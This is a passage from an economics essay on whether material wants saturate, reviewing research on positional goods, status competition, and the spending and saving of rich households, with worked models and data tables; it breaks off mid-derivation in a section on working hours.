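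Spending can even grow because life has got worse. O'Connor describes a theory called defensive growth, in which people buy private replacements for things that growth has damaged. For example, a family might buy a house with a garden because the local park has become unsafe. He cites recent studies that link pollution, distrust and inequality to higher consumption, although these links do not prove causation.

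People may also keep buying because they expect more happiness from it than they get. Easterlin found that people in nearly every country and age group expected to be happier in the future than they were, but average happiness stayed the same.

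## Goods valued for being more than others have

Keynes granted that people's wish to stand above their neighbours may have no limit. The economist Fred Hirsch developed this idea in the 1970s in *Social Limits to Growth*, where he divides the economy into two parts. The material economy produces goods, and some services, that workers can keep making more efficiently. The positional economy consists of goods, jobs and social positions that are scarce by nature or convention, or that get worse as more people use them. In the chapter "The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity", Hirsch argues that no amount of growth can satisfy desires for distinction, exclusive access and leadership.

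Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, accepts that growth can give every family a car but not a holiday home in the Hamptons or a place at Harvard. Lee thinks, however, that Hirsch took this idea in a needlessly gloomy direction.

Economists now usually call a good positional if its value to its owner depends on how much others have. The economist Robert Frank's lecture *Are Positional Externalities Different?* gives the example of a job candidate's suit. If one candidate buys a better suit, the others look worse in theirs. A beach plot is scarce but need not be positional, because someone who wants it only for the sea would enjoy it just as much if everyone else had one too.

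The two cases affect growth differently. Extra spending on beach plots mostly raises their price. When candidates spend more on suits, tailors make more and better suits, and real output rises even if no candidate's chances improve.

In his Forethought essay, Trammell calls goods valued this way "contest goods". His examples include weapons, hacking and cybersecurity, legal services, marketing, religious and political evangelism, and beauty products. Firms and governments buy many of these, so demand for them could keep growing even if consumers had enough. Government purchases of weapons are part of final demand, while a firm's advertising is intermediate demand.

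### A contest between two people

Suppose two dentists share a town's patients in proportion to how much each advertises. If each buys 10 advertisements, each gets half the patients. If one buys 20, she gets two-thirds. Once the other also buys 20, each is back to half, and together they have paid for 20 extra advertisements. Either could now get two-thirds of the patients by buying 40, so both still have an incentive to buy more.

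If person i's utility depends on their share of a good, c_i/C, where c_i is the amount they have and C is the total everyone has, then doubling everyone's amount changes nobody's utility. But each person still gains by buying more if the others don't. When two rivals each have c, a small extra amount raises the buyer's share by 1/(4c) per unit, so doubling both amounts halves the value of another unit. The price halves while the quantity doubles, so spending stays the same.

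That is enough to keep contest goods important in a rich economy. The table adds one to Trammell's earlier example, in which machine-made goods have a utility ceiling and the supply of human work is fixed at 1:

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)) + 4c_i/C

The 4 is an invented weight that makes the arithmetic simple. The economy has two people with equal budgets, and each person's amount of the contest good grows at the same rate as K.

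| K and c_i | Spending on machine-made goods | Spending on human work | Spending on the contest good | Contest good's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 1.49 | 0.37 | 1 | 35% |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 1 | 59% |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.37 | 1 | 73% |

By the last row, almost three-quarters of all spending goes to the contest good. Each person still gets 2 units of utility from it, as in the first row, and would get the same if both had bought a tenth as much.

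Trammell treats steady spending as a natural central case, but points out that contests can behave differently. In a lawsuit, the evidence may decide the outcome once both sides have hired enough lawyers. Further legal work then has little value, and its share of spending falls. In a war, a weaker side may have some chance of winning while armies are small, but very large armies could make victory almost certain for whichever side spends most. The value of outspending the enemy then doesn't fall as both armies grow, and military spending can take an ever larger share of the economy.

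### Whether people care about rank

The best-known evidence comes from Sara Solnick and David Hemenway's survey of 257 staff, faculty and students at Harvard's School of Public Health. According to Harvard Magazine, respondents chose between two worlds. In the first, they would have twice as much as other people. In the second, they would have twice as much as in the first, but less than everyone else. When the question was about income, 48 percent chose the first world, even though their income there would be half as large.

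Another version of the survey asked about two levels of income. A third of respondents said they would rather earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000 than earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. When all the amounts were four times as large, 48 percent chose the lower income that put them ahead of others. This would fit with people caring more about rank once they have enough to live on, though the choices were hypothetical.

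It is also unclear what respondents had in mind. Someone might choose the lower income because richer neighbours would outbid them for a house, which is a worry about prices rather than status. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that answers to these surveys depend on how researchers structure the questions and how much respondents know. It also argues that people pursue higher real income when they make actual choices.

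Data on reported happiness let researchers study relative income without asking people about imaginary worlds. *Neighbors as Negatives* (Luttmer 2004) matched a panel of about 10,000 Americans, interviewed in 1987–88 and again in 1992–94, to average earnings in their local areas of about 150,000 people each. In the simplest comparison, people with twice the household income scored about 0.14 points higher on a seven-point happiness scale, while people living where average earnings were twice as high scored about 0.14 points lower. Taken literally, these results imply that if everyone in an area became richer at the same rate, nobody would be any happier.

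That conclusion is probably too strong, because errors in reported income make the effect of people's own income on happiness look smaller than it is. When Luttmer used people's occupations and industries to correct for this, the effect of their own income became larger than that of their neighbours' earnings. If so, raising everyone's income would still make people happier, although the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant.

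Cheerful people may tend to live in poorer places, so Luttmer checked this by looking at changes in the same people's happiness over time. The effect of neighbours' earnings was about as large as before but only marginally significant, and when he also left out people who had moved, the estimate was too imprecise to be useful. Other results fit better with the explanation that people compare themselves with their neighbours. The effect was stronger among people who socialised with their neighbours, and came almost entirely from neighbours with the same level of education. If house prices were responsible, the effect would probably have differed between renters and homeowners, but it did not. Luttmer also looked at how often people worried about money or argued with their spouses, and concluded that people in rich areas were not just rating their happiness more strictly.

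*Inequality at Work* (Card, Mas and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment at the University of California that tested comparison more directly. A newspaper had put the salaries of all state employees online, and the researchers e-mailed a random selection of staff at three campuses to tell them about the website. The e-mail raised the share who used it from about 19 percent to nearly 50 percent. A few days later the researchers surveyed everyone about their jobs and matched 6,411 of the responses to salary records.

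Among people paid less than the median for their department and type of job, those who got the e-mail were about a tenth of a standard deviation less satisfied. The share who said they were very likely to look for a new job was also 4.3 percentage points, or about a fifth, higher. People paid above the median were no more satisfied than before. The effects were concentrated in the lowest-paid quarter of each department, and a person's rank mattered more than the size of the pay gap.

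This is stronger evidence than Luttmer's because the e-mail went to randomly chosen employees. It also counts against the idea that people care about colleagues' pay only as a guide to their own prospects, since learning that colleagues earn more would then be good news. But only about 20 percent of employees answered the survey, and the satisfaction score included a question about whether pay was fair. Some low-paid staff may have been angry about unfair treatment and not especially interested in status.

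The results also differ from the c_i/C formula, in which one person's loss of share is another's gain. At the university, people at the bottom lost satisfaction, but people at the top gained none. If spending works the same way, a contest could leave people worse off on average even before counting what they spent on it.

None of these studies observed what people bought. The Dutch Postcode Lottery makes that possible, because each week it picks a postcode at random and gives cash and a new BMW to players who live there. *The Effects of Lottery Prizes on Winners and Their Neighbors* (Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues, 2011) found that most BMW winners did not keep the car, but that the prizes affected their neighbours. According to figures from a working-paper version, quoted by the economist Chris Blattman, having an immediate neighbour win raised a household's chance of buying a car within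 six months by close to 7 percentage points, and its main car was half a year newer on average.

According to Card and colleagues, the lottery researchers found that neighbours of winners did not become less happy, which makes envy a less likely explanation for the neighbours' car purchases. The neighbours may instead have noticed how nice a new car was. One reader of Blattman's post wondered whether they had bought the winners' unwanted BMWs at a discount. Some may have bought a car sooner than planned, which would raise spending for six months but not over a lifetime. The study is good evidence that neighbours influence purchases, but weaker evidence that competition for status keeps total spending growing.

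### When inventors work on status goods

Hirsch thought of positional goods as things nobody can produce more of. Cooper, García-Peñalosa and Funk (2001), in *Status Effects and Negative Utility Growth*, instead start from the observation that firms keep inventing new ones. An earlier version (Cooper and García-Peñalosa, 1998) gives the examples of designer jeans, fashionable trainers and mobile phones, which companies developed from work clothes, sports shoes and two-way radios.

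In the 1998 version, people divide their budgets between a normal good, which they enjoy for its own sake, and a status good, which matters only for rank. In simplified notation:

u = ln(q × y) + s × (people below me − people above me)

Here y is the amount of the normal good, q is its quality, and s is the status good's prestige, meaning how much it matters to outrank someone. People compare themselves only with a peer group whose members all have the same income. Each tries to buy slightly more of the status good than the others, so anyone who bought a predictable amount would be outdone. In equilibrium, they choose their amounts at random within a range.

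For a group of two, the average share of the budget that goes to the status good is

1 − (1 − e^(−2s))/(2s)

The share is 9 percent when s is 0.1, 37 percent when s is 0.5 and 75 percent when s is 2. Someone who spent nothing on status would have the whole budget for normal goods but would certainly lose the contest, which would lower their utility by s. In equilibrium, everyone's expected utility equals that person's, because if any other choice were better, people would switch to it and drive up the spending needed to win. Greater prestige therefore makes the whole group worse off.

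In this model, growth comes from research by a fixed number of skilled workers. Firms can use them to improve the normal good or to raise the prestige of the status good, for example through advertising. As prestige rises, people spend more on status, so firms earn more by raising it further, and they move workers away from normal goods. Eventually all the skilled workers work on status goods. The normal good stops improving, and everyone's utility falls year after year even though innovation continues.

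Cooper and García-Peñalosa call this result extreme. It depends on a utility function in which improvements in normal goods never shift any spending back to them from status goods. If they did, utility could rise, fall or stay level in the long run, though its growth rate would always be lower than it could be. The model also fixes the number of production workers, so the quantity of goods never grows. It explains how innovation can fail to improve lives, but not how status-seeking might make GDP rise.

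The sharp line between normal and status goods also matters, because many goods are both. A new phone may impress the neighbours, but it also takes better photographs. And if luxuries become cheap necessities, as Du and colleagues found in their barcode data, research driven by competition for status can later benefit people who never competed for it. *Dynamic inefficiency by promoting relative consumption* adds that promoting products as status symbols can raise profits and so encourage firms to invent new goods, which offsets some of the harm.

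A later model by the economist Dennis Snower and a co-author includes what people give up to compete. In the model, as technology advances, people narrow their social circles and spend less effort on relationships that benefit others and more on seeking status. Once status goods exceed a certain share of production, further technical progress makes society worse off. Like the 1998 model, it shows that this is possible, but not that any country has reached that point.

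### Leisure and the choice of rivals

People compete more over some goods than others. *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, collects several surveys that show this. A random sample of Swedes cared a lot about how their income and cars compared with other people's, but not about how their leisure or car safety compared. In another study, relative position mattered more for houses and cars than for holidays and insurance, although many people cared about it for holidays and insurance too.

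Frank (2005) argues in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* that the harm arises because people compete harder over some goods than others. Suppose two neighbours would both like to work 35 hours a week, but each works 40 to afford a better car than the other. They end up with equally good cars and five fewer hours of rest each. If they competed just as hard over free time, neither would have a reason to trade it for a better car. Because they don't, they can go on working and buying long after they would have preferred to stop. This could be one reason why working hours stayed far above the fifteen a week that Keynes predicted.

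In the 1998 model, a tax on status goods makes people better off because it shifts workers from making status goods to making normal ones. Frank proposes a remedy modelled on the charges governments impose on polluters. Either policy might reduce measured output while improving people's lives, particularly if they took the gain as leisure.

People can also escape a contest by changing whom they compare themselves with. Someone who feels poor in a rich suburb can move to a cheaper one, or spend more time with friends who don't care about cars. If this were easy, comparison would do little to sustain spending. But Luttmer cites psychological work suggesting that people choose badly. A family may buy a small house in a wealthy area because it would impress their current neighbours, without realising how soon they will compare it with the larger houses around it. People have even less choice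 at work. In the salary experiment, 87 percent of the new users surveyed at the Los Angeles campus looked up colleagues in their own department.

### Competing to own more

People can try to get ahead of others without buying more for themselves. Trammell describes a spectrum that runs from useless monuments to productive assets that others admire, such as sports teams, racehorses, newspapers and famous hotels. He suspects that status was part of why Elon Musk bought Twitter and founded SpaceX, and why Jeff Bezos founded Blue Origin. In the purest version, people compete over their rank on a list of the richest.

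Trammell expects this kind of competition to become more important, because people who compete by investing accumulate more wealth than people who compete by consuming. He argues that if machines could build more machines without human help, two people each trying to own more capital than the other could be enough to push capital's share of income towards 100 percent, even if neither wanted to consume more.

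How much billionaires' competition for rank adds to production depends on what they buy. Founding a rocket company means building factories and engines, whereas buying Twitter mostly changed who owned it. A billionaire can also move up the wealth rankings because share prices rise, without anyone building anything.

Comparing wealth can even make everyone better off. Strulik (2013), in *How Status Concerns Can Make Us Rich and Happy*, models an economy in which some people compare their wealth with the average and others don't. Those who compare save more, which gives the next generation more capital to work with and raises everyone's wages. If people discount the future by 2 percent a year and a generation lasts 25 years, those who don't compare save 38 percent of their wages. If nearly everyone compares, and gives relative wealth half the weight in their future utility, average saving is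 55 percent. People who compare are hurt by having more rivals, but both groups are better off in the long run because that loss has a limit and the gain from higher wages keeps growing.

Strulik's result relies on two assumptions that favour growth: that doubling the capital stock always doubles output, and that utility rises with the logarithm of consumption, so it has no ceiling. If utility did have a ceiling, the gain from higher wages would be limited and might never make up for the loss from having more rivals. People would still save to get ahead, and the economy could go on accumulating capital, but the extra output would benefit them less and less.

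Most people probably compare both their wealth and their consumption with other people's. *Positional preferences and efficiency in a dynamic economy* (Aronsson, Ghosh and Wendner, 2023) finds that under certain conditions the two kinds of comparison together cause no inefficiency. One plausible reason is that the wish to consume more than others encourages people to spend now, while the wish to be wealthier encourages them to save. Whether competition for status leads an economy to produce more consumer goods or more factories depends on which wish is stronger, particularly among the rich, who have the most money to compete with.

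## What rich households spend and save

Households that can afford nearly anything offer a fairly direct test of whether material wants run out. If wants do run out, spending should stop rising with wealth somewhere near the top. In American data, spending keeps rising, but much more slowly than wealth.

### How spending compares with wealth

The clearest comparison comes from Gaillard, Hellwig and colleagues (2023), in *Consumption, Wealth, and Income Inequality*. They used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which asks the same American households about their spending, earnings and assets. Near the top, all of these follow a pattern called a Pareto tail, in which the number of households above an amount falls by the same factor each time the amount doubles. For amounts x above the point m where the tail starts,

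share of the tail above x = (m/x)^ζ

The Pareto coefficient, ζ, measures how quickly large amounts become rare. If ζ is 1, doubling an amount halves the number of households with at least that much, and if ζ is 3, doubling it cuts the number to an eighth. A lower coefficient therefore means more inequality.

The first column of the table gives estimates from Gaillard and colleagues, who corrected for rich people's tendency to skip surveys and for spending and assets that respondents leave out. The other columns follow from the formula.

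| | Coefficient | Share of the tail with at least twice the starting amount | Threshold for the top 0.05% as a multiple of the threshold for the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 3.02 | 12% | 4.6 |
| Labour income | 2.30 | 20% | 7.4 |
| Wealth | 1.35 | 39% | 30 |
| Capital income | 1.12 | 46% | 61 |

A household needs 30 times as much wealth to move from the richest 5 percent into the richest 0.05 percent, but only 4.6 times as much consumption to make the same move in the consumption ranking. If households held the same place in both rankings, those with ten times the wealth would consume about 2.8 times as much. Their places sometimes differ, and in the survey households with ten times the wealth consume only about twice as much.

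Consumption still shows no sign of an upper limit. If nobody wanted to consume more than some fixed amount, no household in the data would exceed it. A Pareto distribution has no upper limit, and statistical tests rejected that pattern for consumption in only one of the nine survey waves. A separate survey shows that the Pareto coefficient for consumption fell from above 4 in 1970 to around 3.5 in the mid-1990s, which means the biggest spenders pulled further ahead of everyone else.

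These results are weaker evidence about billionaires. The tail for consumption starts at about $82,000 a year and the tail for wealth at about $785,000, in 2016 dollars, so many of the households in these tails are prosperous professionals. The survey also omits purchases of jets, yachts and art. Gaillard and colleagues reply that the pattern is clear without observing the very richest. That is a good defence of the coefficient, but people's wants could still run out at a level of spending that few survey respondents reach. In the 2004 data, the top 3 percent of spenders mostly fell slightly below the line that fitted the others, although the numbers there are noisy.

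### Why the gap suggests that people value wealth itself

In economists' standard models, people save only to consume later or to protect themselves against bad years. If the marginal utility of consumption c is c^(−η), someone whose wealth doubles will want to double their consumption in every future year, because that leaves the value of a dollar this year unchanged relative to a dollar next year. Wages matter less as wealth grows, so consumption among the very rich should be proportional to wealth, and the upper tails of the consumption and wealth distributions should have the same coefficient.

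Gaillard and colleagues checked whether a more realistic version of this model could explain the gap at the levels of wealth people actually have. When everyone earned the same return on their savings, the model matched the spread of consumption but produced too few large fortunes. Letting some people earn higher returns produced the fortunes, but their owners spent far more than real rich households do.

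The model fitted both only when people also got utility from being wealthy. With a for wealth and κ for the weight people give it, the formula is

u = c^(1−η)/(1−η) + κ × a^(1−ν)/(1−ν)

The parameter η measures how quickly the marginal utility of consumption falls as consumption rises, and ν measures the same for wealth. Gaillard and colleagues set η at 2, a standard value, and estimated ν at 0.76. If consumption and wealth both rose 100-fold, the marginal utility of consumption would fall 10,000-fold and that of wealth only about 33-fold. People therefore spend a smaller share of their money as they get richer. In the full model, where richer people also earn higher returns, 100 times the wealth eventually goes with about 10 times the consumption.

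Taken literally, these numbers mean that there is a ceiling on utility from consumption but not on utility from wealth. That ceiling comes from the researchers' choice of η, not from their data. They also say they do not try to explain why people would value wealth. Their estimate measures how strongly something competes with consumption for rich people's money, but does not identify what it is.

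Rich households' low spending is not explained by having their money tied up in houses and businesses, because the share of wealth in bank accounts, bonds and similar assets is about 10 percent from the middle of the wealth distribution to the 99th percentile. Old people's retirement savings don't explain it either, since the same ranking of coefficients appears among households headed by people aged 19 to 45. Taxes are not the whole explanation, because although they make take-home pay more equal than gross pay, consumption is more equal still.

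### Whether richer people save a larger share

Saving rates rise steeply with a household's income in any one year. In 2004 estimates by Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes, reproduced in a lecture by the economist Amir Sufi, households between the 60th and 80th income percentiles saved about 17 percent of their income, the top 5 percent saved 37 percent, and the top 1 percent saved 51 percent.

Some households with high incomes save a large share only because their income is temporarily high. A dentist who sells her practice has an unusually large income that year and saves most of it, even if she saved little before. Economists have therefore tried since the 1950s to compare saving with lifetime income.

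Llanes, Thompson and Volz (2025), in *Do the Rich Really Save More?*, estimated lifetime earnings for American households headed by people aged 48 to 62, using a 2022 Federal Reserve survey that deliberately includes many wealthy families. They then divided each group's wealth by its lifetime earnings. Unlike most earlier researchers, they counted traditional pensions and Social Security, which make up much of ordinary households' savings, as part of wealth.

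| Position by lifetime earnings | Wealth ÷ lifetime earnings | Without unrealised capital gains |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom six tenths | about 0.25 | about 0.20 |
| Ninth tenth | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Top tenth, except the top 2% | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Top 2% | 1.01 | 0.71 |

Excluding unrealised capital gains, which are increases in the value of assets the owner has not sold, makes the differences smaller. But the top 2 percent still hold more than three times as much wealth, relative to what they earned, as the bottom 60 percent. Inheritances do not seem to explain the difference.

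The ratios also reflect investment returns, so they are not saving rates. The top 2 percent own slightly more than they ever earned from their jobs and businesses, which is more than they could have accumulated by saving part of those earnings without a return. A household with steady earnings that saves 15 percent of them for 35 years ends up with a ratio of 0.21 if its savings earn 2 percent a year, and 0.48 if they earn 6 percent. Excluding unrealised gains removes part of this effect, but reinvested interest and dividends still count. Some of the gap could therefore come from higher returns rather than more saving.

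In Norway, however, the rich do not seem to put aside a larger share of their income than others. Llanes and colleagues summarise this finding by Fagereng and co-authors, who used tax records to rank families by wealth. The wealth of the rich grew faster because their assets rose in price and they did not spend the gains.

Much of the disagreement comes from whether studies rank households by lifetime earnings or by wealth. Suppose two surgeons earn the same salary, and one saves half of it while the other saves nothing. A ranking by lifetime earnings treats them as equals, but a ranking by wealth puts the saver near the top, so wealthy people will appear to save more whether or not high earners do. Retirement makes the wealthy appear to save less, because many people are wealthiest just as they stop earning and start living on their savings. When Fagereng and co-authors compared families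 of similar age, the wealthiest of those aged 30 to 59 saved a larger share of their income. Among the youngest and oldest families, the saving rate dipped at the very top, perhaps because those groups include heirs and comfortable pensioners.

Another part of the disagreement comes from how company profits are counted. If a firm earns $10 million, pays $4 million in dividends and spends $6 million on a new factory, its shares should rise in value by about $6 million. A household's tax records show that as a capital gain, but in the national accounts the owners have saved $6 million through their company. Llanes and colleagues cite a rough calculation that counts such reinvested profits as saving in the Norwegian figures. In it, saving rates do rise among the wealthiest few percent.

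An unspent capital gain is only weak evidence that the owner's wants are satisfied. If a share price rises because the company will pay higher dividends, the owner can afford to consume more. But the price may also rise because interest rates have fallen and investors will pay more for the same dividends, which leaves an owner who lives on those dividends with no more income than before.

### People who move between wealth groups

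The United States has no public records that follow the very rich from year to year. Researchers have often compared the average wealth of this year's richest tenth with that of last year's, even though some of the people are different.

Van Langenhove (2025), in *Saving Rate Heterogeneity across the Wealth Distribution in the United States*, corrects for changes in who belongs to each wealth group by checking how much its current members owned before. Suppose the richest tenth owned an average of $2 million per household in both years, but this year's members averaged only $1.8 million last year. The usual method compares the two group averages and finds no saving, while the corrected method finds $200,000 per household.

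The corrected estimate is that the top tenth saves 53 percent of its new resources, meaning after-tax income plus capital gains and inheritances. An earlier study that used the usual method estimated 35 to 38 percent for the top 1 percent and 7 to 15 percent for the rest of the top tenth, although it measured income more narrowly. Van Langenhove also finds that the usual method exaggerates the difference in saving between the rich and the middle, because the error is larger for the middle.

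But the corrected method may overstate saving by the rich. It selects households that are at the top after the year's gains and losses, so it includes people whose shares have just soared and leaves out those whose shares have just crashed. In the example, last year's richest tenth might now own only $1.8 million each, and someone who followed that group over the year would conclude that the rich were losing money.

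As in Norway, most of the saving comes from gains in asset prices, which account for more than 80 percent of saving in the top tenth. The share of new resources that people actively put aside is roughly flat across the upper half of the wealth distribution, then falls at the top. Nearly 30 percent of the wealthiest households lost wealth in a typical period.

### Saving by the top 1 percent

The richest Americans together now save a great deal. In *The Saving Glut of the Rich*, Mian, Straub and Sufi (2020) estimated saving by the top 1 percent in three ways and compared it with national income.

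| Method | Earlier period | 2008–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Income minus consumption, incomes from tax records | 5.3% | 8.5% |
| Income minus consumption, incomes from the Congressional Budget Office | 3.6% | 6.3% |
| Change in wealth, excluding price gains | 2.6% | 5.0% |

The earlier period is 1963 to 1982, except in the second row, where the data start in 1979. Net investment in the United States, which is investment minus the wear on existing buildings and machines, was 4.6 percent of national income from 2008 to 2016. The top 1 percent saved more than the country's net investment on all three estimates.

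This increase doesn't show that the rich came closer to having enough. No survey has followed the top 1 percent's spending for that long, so in the first two methods Mian and colleagues assumed that the group always consumed the same fraction of its income. Estimated saving therefore rose simply because income rose. Mian and colleagues think the true fraction probably fell, since the group's average after-tax income grew from $418,000 in 1982 to about $1 million in 2016, adjusted for inflation. A falling fraction would make the increase in saving even larger. The third method doesn't need the assumption, but it compares different people in different years, a problem Van Langenhove tries to correct.

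In the latest version of the paper, Mian and colleagues conclude that this saving financed much of the borrowing by middle-class Americans before 2008 and by the federal government afterwards. Mian (2026) argues in *The Debt-Inequality Cycle* that such saving can force governments to keep running deficits to avoid recessions.

### What high earners do with a little more

Someone can save a large part of their income and still spend most of an unexpected bonus. Economists call the share of an extra dollar that a household spends its marginal propensity to consume. *Using Tax Kinks to Estimate the Marginal Propensity to Consume* (Gillitzer, Landersø and colleagues, 2025) estimates this share for Danish taxpayers whose earnings were near the threshold for the top tax rate.

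Above that threshold, each extra krone of pay adds less to both take-home income and consumption than it does below. If it adds 20 øre less to take-home income and 12 øre less to consumption, people spend 60 percent of the difference in take-home income. The estimate from the Danish data was 60 percent, with a margin of error of about 20 points either way. People just above or below the threshold in one year were not systematically on the same side in later years, so the estimate mainly concerns temporary changes in income.

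Standard models predict that people this well off would save most of a temporary gain, so the result is good evidence that ordinary high earners have plenty of uses for more money. It does not conflict with the saving figures for the top 1 percent. The tax-policy site Austaxpolicy describes the people studied as upper-middle-income wage earners, and the study left out the self-employed. A billionaire whose shares pay a special dividend may not change any purchases, even though a Danish engineer may spend most of a bonus on a new kitchen.

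### The dispute over who does America's spending

In 2025, American newspapers began reporting an estimate by Moody's Analytics, an economic research firm, that the rich were responsible for about half of all consumer spending. Moody's put the share of the top tenth by income at 49.2 percent in the second quarter of that year, the highest since its series began in 1989 (Bloomberg, *Top 10% of Earners Drive a Growing Share of US Consumer Spending*, 2025). In June 2026, *The richest 20% are the only ones powering the U.S. economy* (Pringle, 2026) reported that Moody's put the top fifth's share at 60 percent. Moody's also estimated that the top fifth's spending had grown by 4 percent after inflation in a year, while everyone else's had not grown.

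Moody's estimates each income group's spending without observing what anyone buys. *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?* (Horwich, 2026) explains that Moody's combines Federal Reserve data on financial assets with a survey of household wealth to estimate how much each group saves. It then subtracts that saving from the group's after-tax income and treats the rest as spending. If it underestimates saving by $100 billion, it overestimates spending by $100 billion. Estimates of saving at the top depend heavily on how researchers treat price gains and people who move between groups, so Moody's spending figures are weak evidence that rich households are a long way from having enough.

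Surveys that ask people about their purchases give much lower figures. In the government's Consumer Expenditure Surveys, the top tenth accounted for 23 percent of spending in 2024 and spent less than in 2023. An experimental government series that adds items such as employers' health insurance put the share at 25.7 percent in 2023, almost the same as its 26.3 percent for 2000. The consulting firm Beacon Economics puts the top fifth's share in the survey data in the high thirties.

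The Pareto estimates provide a rough check. In 2004, the threshold for the top tenth of spenders was 1.84 times average consumption. With a Pareto coefficient of 3, average consumption above a threshold is 1.5 times the threshold, so the top tenth consumed about 2.8 times the overall average, or about 28 percent of the total. Ranking households by income instead would give the top tenth a lower share, because some high-income households spend little.

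The surveys now capture less than 60 percent of the consumer spending in the national accounts, and the top fifth makes 38 percent of the purchases they do capture. If the surveys captured 60 percent, the top fifth would have to account for more than nine-tenths of the missing spending for its share of all consumer spending to reach 60 percent. Much of the missing spending is health care that employers or the government pay for, and the rich receive far less than nine-tenths of that.

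Billionaires can't make up the difference either. Horwich notes that surveys surely miss most of the country's roughly 1,100 billionaires. If each spent $50 million a year, the total would be $55 billion, about 0.3 percent of American consumer spending. Each would have to spend more than $4 billion a year to raise the top tenth's share of that spending from 26 to 49 percent.

Beacon also points out that the top fifth receives only about half of after-tax income. Suppose total income is 100, people spend 95 of it, and the top fifth does 60 percent of the spending. The top fifth would then spend 57 on an income of 50, while everyone else would save almost a quarter of their income. Rich people can spend more than their income by selling shares or borrowing against them, but as a description of a normal year, these figures contradict nearly all the evidence on saving.

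Horwich reports that economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, whose method was similar to Moody's, partly support its findings. They put the top fifth's share of spending at 57 percent between 2020 and 2025, but found that it had already reached 53 percent by the 1990s, so their estimates show a much smaller rise than Moody's do. The New York Fed, which tracks retail purchases by 200,000 households, found that since 2020 spending had grown by 36 percent among the top third and 29 percent among the bottom third, without adjusting for inflation.

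The top tenth's true share of spending is probably much closer to the survey figures than to half. It is less certain whether its spending has grown unusually fast since 2020, because surveys that include few very rich people could miss a boom in their spending.

### What the very rich buy and give away

Rich households differ much more in some kinds of spending than in others. Gaillard and colleagues estimated Pareto coefficients of above 4 for food, 2.65 for both health care and recreation, 2.3 for housing and 1.6 for charitable donations. These coefficients imply that the top 0.05 percent of spenders on food start at about 3 times the spending level at which the top 5 percent start. The ratio is about 6 for recreation, 7 for housing and 18 for donations.

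This fits the earlier evidence on single goods, since people can eat only so much but can always buy a house in a better place.

Donations are almost as unequal as wealth, but they are a small part of total spending, and leaving them out raises the coefficient for consumption only from 3.02 to 3.08. Their inequality suggests that as people become very rich, they find it easier to think of ways to benefit others with their money than of things to buy for themselves.

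The figures for luxuries are the least reliable. When Gaillard and colleagues scaled up the survey answers to match national totals, recreation's share of the budget for a household at the 80th percentile rose from 13.5 to 23 percent. People seem to forget or hide a lot of this spending, and nobody knows whether the rich do so more than others.

There is almost no data on how much billionaires consume. A household with $1 million in wealth might consume $90,000 a year. If the survey's patterns held at higher levels of wealth, a household with $1 billion would consume between about $800,000 and $2.8 million a year. Anyone who runs a large yacht spends far more, so the extrapolation fails for some people. Even so, $1 billion invested at 4 percent yields $40 million a year, so a family could spend $20 million a year and still get richer.

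### Having enough, and other reasons not to spend

Rich people may save even when they still want more things. If another holiday home would add even a little to their utility, they must have some other motive for saving the money instead. Even a weak motive can be enough once extra consumption adds very little.

One such motive is fear of bad luck, such as a lawsuit, a market crash or years of expensive nursing care. This fear explains much of the saving by people with modest wealth, but it is hard to see what risk would require a billionaire to save a second billion dollars. The models that Gaillard and colleagues rejected already included uncertain incomes and investment returns.

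People may also save for their heirs, in which case the utility from wealth in the formula can represent the pleasure of knowing that their children will inherit it. The gap between wealth and consumption among people under 46 does not rule this out, since someone can start building a family fortune at an early age. But this leaves open whether wants saturate, because the children will also have to decide whether to spend the money.

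Control can matter more than money to people who own companies. A founder with 60 percent of a company worth $1 billion could sell shares for $200 million, but would then own 40 percent and could be outvoted. This may explain why some entrepreneurs leave enormous capital gains untouched, but it is a poor explanation for why rich people hold other assets. Mian and colleagues traced the investments of the top 1 percent through banks and funds, and found that almost two-thirds of the increase in their accumulation of financial assets since the 1980s consisted of claims on household and government debt, which carry no voting rights.

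Competition for rank would explain why people want wealth of any kind. Gaillard and colleagues fitted their model assuming that people care about their wealth relative to the average, but noted that this assumption didn't affect the results. The data therefore fit equally well whether people want to be richer than others or simply like being rich. Trammell suggests that people save for goods nobody has invented yet, a motive that would also be hard to distinguish from these two in a survey of wealth and spending.

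Someone who has enough and doesn't care about heirs, control or rank has no reason to earn more, but someone who does care may go on building a business for decades. In 2010 the investor Warren Buffett pledged to give away more than 99 percent of his fortune. He wrote that spending more than 1 percent of it on himself and his family would not make them any happier, but he kept running his company until he was 95.

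## What happens to growth when consumers have enough

Suppose an economy consists of workers who live on their wages. Each hour of their work produces 2 percent more every year, but the amount they want to consume stays the same. After 35 years, an hour's work produces twice as much. The table shows three possible outcomes at that point, with hours and output both starting at 100.

| Outcome | Hours | Output | What it requires |
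|---|---|---|---|
| People work less | 50 | 100 | They can choose their hours, and no new product tempts them |
| Firms invent things people want | 100 | 200 | Inventing new products is profitable |
| Firms cannot sell what they could make | 50 | 100 | People still want full-time pay so that they can save, and nobody invests the extra savings |

GDP is the same in the first and third rows, even though everyone might work 20 hours a week in one and half the workers might have no job in the other.

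### Taking the gain as free time

If hours fell by 2 percent a year, a 40-hour week would shrink to 20 hours in 35 years and to 15 in about 50. Actual hours have fallen much more slowly. Boppart and Krusell (2016), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, find that yearly hours per person fell by about 0.46 percent a year across 25 countries between 1870 and 1998. They put the usual rate at 0.3 to 0.5 percent, and at the middle of that range hours take roughly 175 years to halve. Hours per person in the United States have shown no downward trend since 1950, but only because a larger share of Americans took jobs while hours per worker kept falling.

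A higher wage affects working hours in two opposite ways. It makes people richer, so they can afford more rest, which economists call the income effect. It also means they lose more pay for each hour of rest, which economists call the substitution effect. Which effect is larger depends on η, the elasticity of marginal utility.

To see this, suppose people consume their wages, so that c = w × h, where w is the hourly wage and h is hours worked. Suppose also that the burden of one more hour is proportional to the hours already worked. People stop working when the pay for another hour is worth exactly as much to them as the burden:

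w × c^(−η) = h

Substituting w × h for c gives

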